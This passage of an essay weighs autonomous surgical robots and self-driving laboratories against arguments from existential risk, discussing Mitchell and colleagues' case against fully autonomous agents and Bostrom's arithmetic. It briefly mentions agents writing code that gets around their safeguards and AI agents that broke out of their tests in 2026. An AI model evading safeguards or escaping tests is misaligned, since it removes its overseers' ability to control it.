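Autonomous surgery would become part of an existential risk only if three other conditions were met. The same AI systems would also have to run much of the economy, the government or the armed forces. People would have to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would itself be a disaster. And there would have to be no realistic way to rebuild the lost skills or replace the systems. Surgery would then be one dependency among many, and removing the robots from operating theatres would do little to restore human control.

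Losing human surgeons could make another catastrophe worse. If a war or solar storm destroyed electronics across a continent, many more of the injured would die without human surgeons to treat them. That is a good reason to keep some surgeons in practice, though the additional deaths would be far from a threat to humanity's whole future.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject full autonomy. They describe five levels of AI agent, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code beyond limits people set in advance. They examine how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that risk rises as people give up control. They find "no clear benefit" in the top level and prefer agents that leave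 people some control.

Mitchell and colleagues' strongest argument is that an agent able to write any code may also be able to write code that gets around its safeguards. They name autonomous surgeons as a case in which such a failure could kill. But "full autonomy" means something different to them than it does in surgery. A robot that ran a fixed policy in an empty operating theatre would not be fully autonomous in their sense, because it could not rewrite its own program. AutoDNA comes closer because it writes the code that runs its instruments, although it uses commands that people have defined. The AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 are the best examples of what Mitchell and colleagues fear.

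In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. This example supports independent checks wherever there is time for them, but it is weaker support for having a surgeon watch scissors that close in less than a second.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that others hope for large benefits from fully autonomous AI, including help with hunger and climate change. They reply that even very capable AI should stay under some human control. This is persuasive for general-purpose agents, which can usually do the same work within limits, but less so for a machine with one narrow job in a place where no human could do it.

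### What caution would cost

About 295,000 eligible Americans a year go without clot removal after a stroke. If a safe autonomous robot could treat a tenth of them, each year of delay would leave nearly 30,000 people untreated. In hospitals that have no specialist, requiring one to stand beside every robot would have almost the same effect as banning the robots.

Bostrom's arithmetic seems to show that such costs hardly matter. He estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

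10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. On this reasoning, even a minuscule chance that surgical robots contribute to a catastrophe would outweigh every stroke patient they could save. But the calculation works only if banning the robots lowers the risk, and it might not. A ban could also leave people less able to cope with some other disaster. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the huge number gives no guidance, whereas the harm to stroke patients is fairly certain. Limits on automated AI research have a better claim to this argument, because there is a plausible account of how they would lower the risk.

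Human oversight slows science less than it may seem. Most of the speed of a self-driving laboratory comes from robots that work through the night, which they can do while people choose the goals and check the important results. Hosseini doubts that full autonomy would bring much extra benefit. He argues that estimates of its savings often leave out the cost of developing the systems, checking their output and redoing faulty work, and that climate change needs better policies more than new findings. He is right about climate policy, but patients whose diseases have no treatment do need new findings. Some could die if checking delayed a promising drug by even a month, so a laboratory should focus its limited human attention on the results that people are about to act on.
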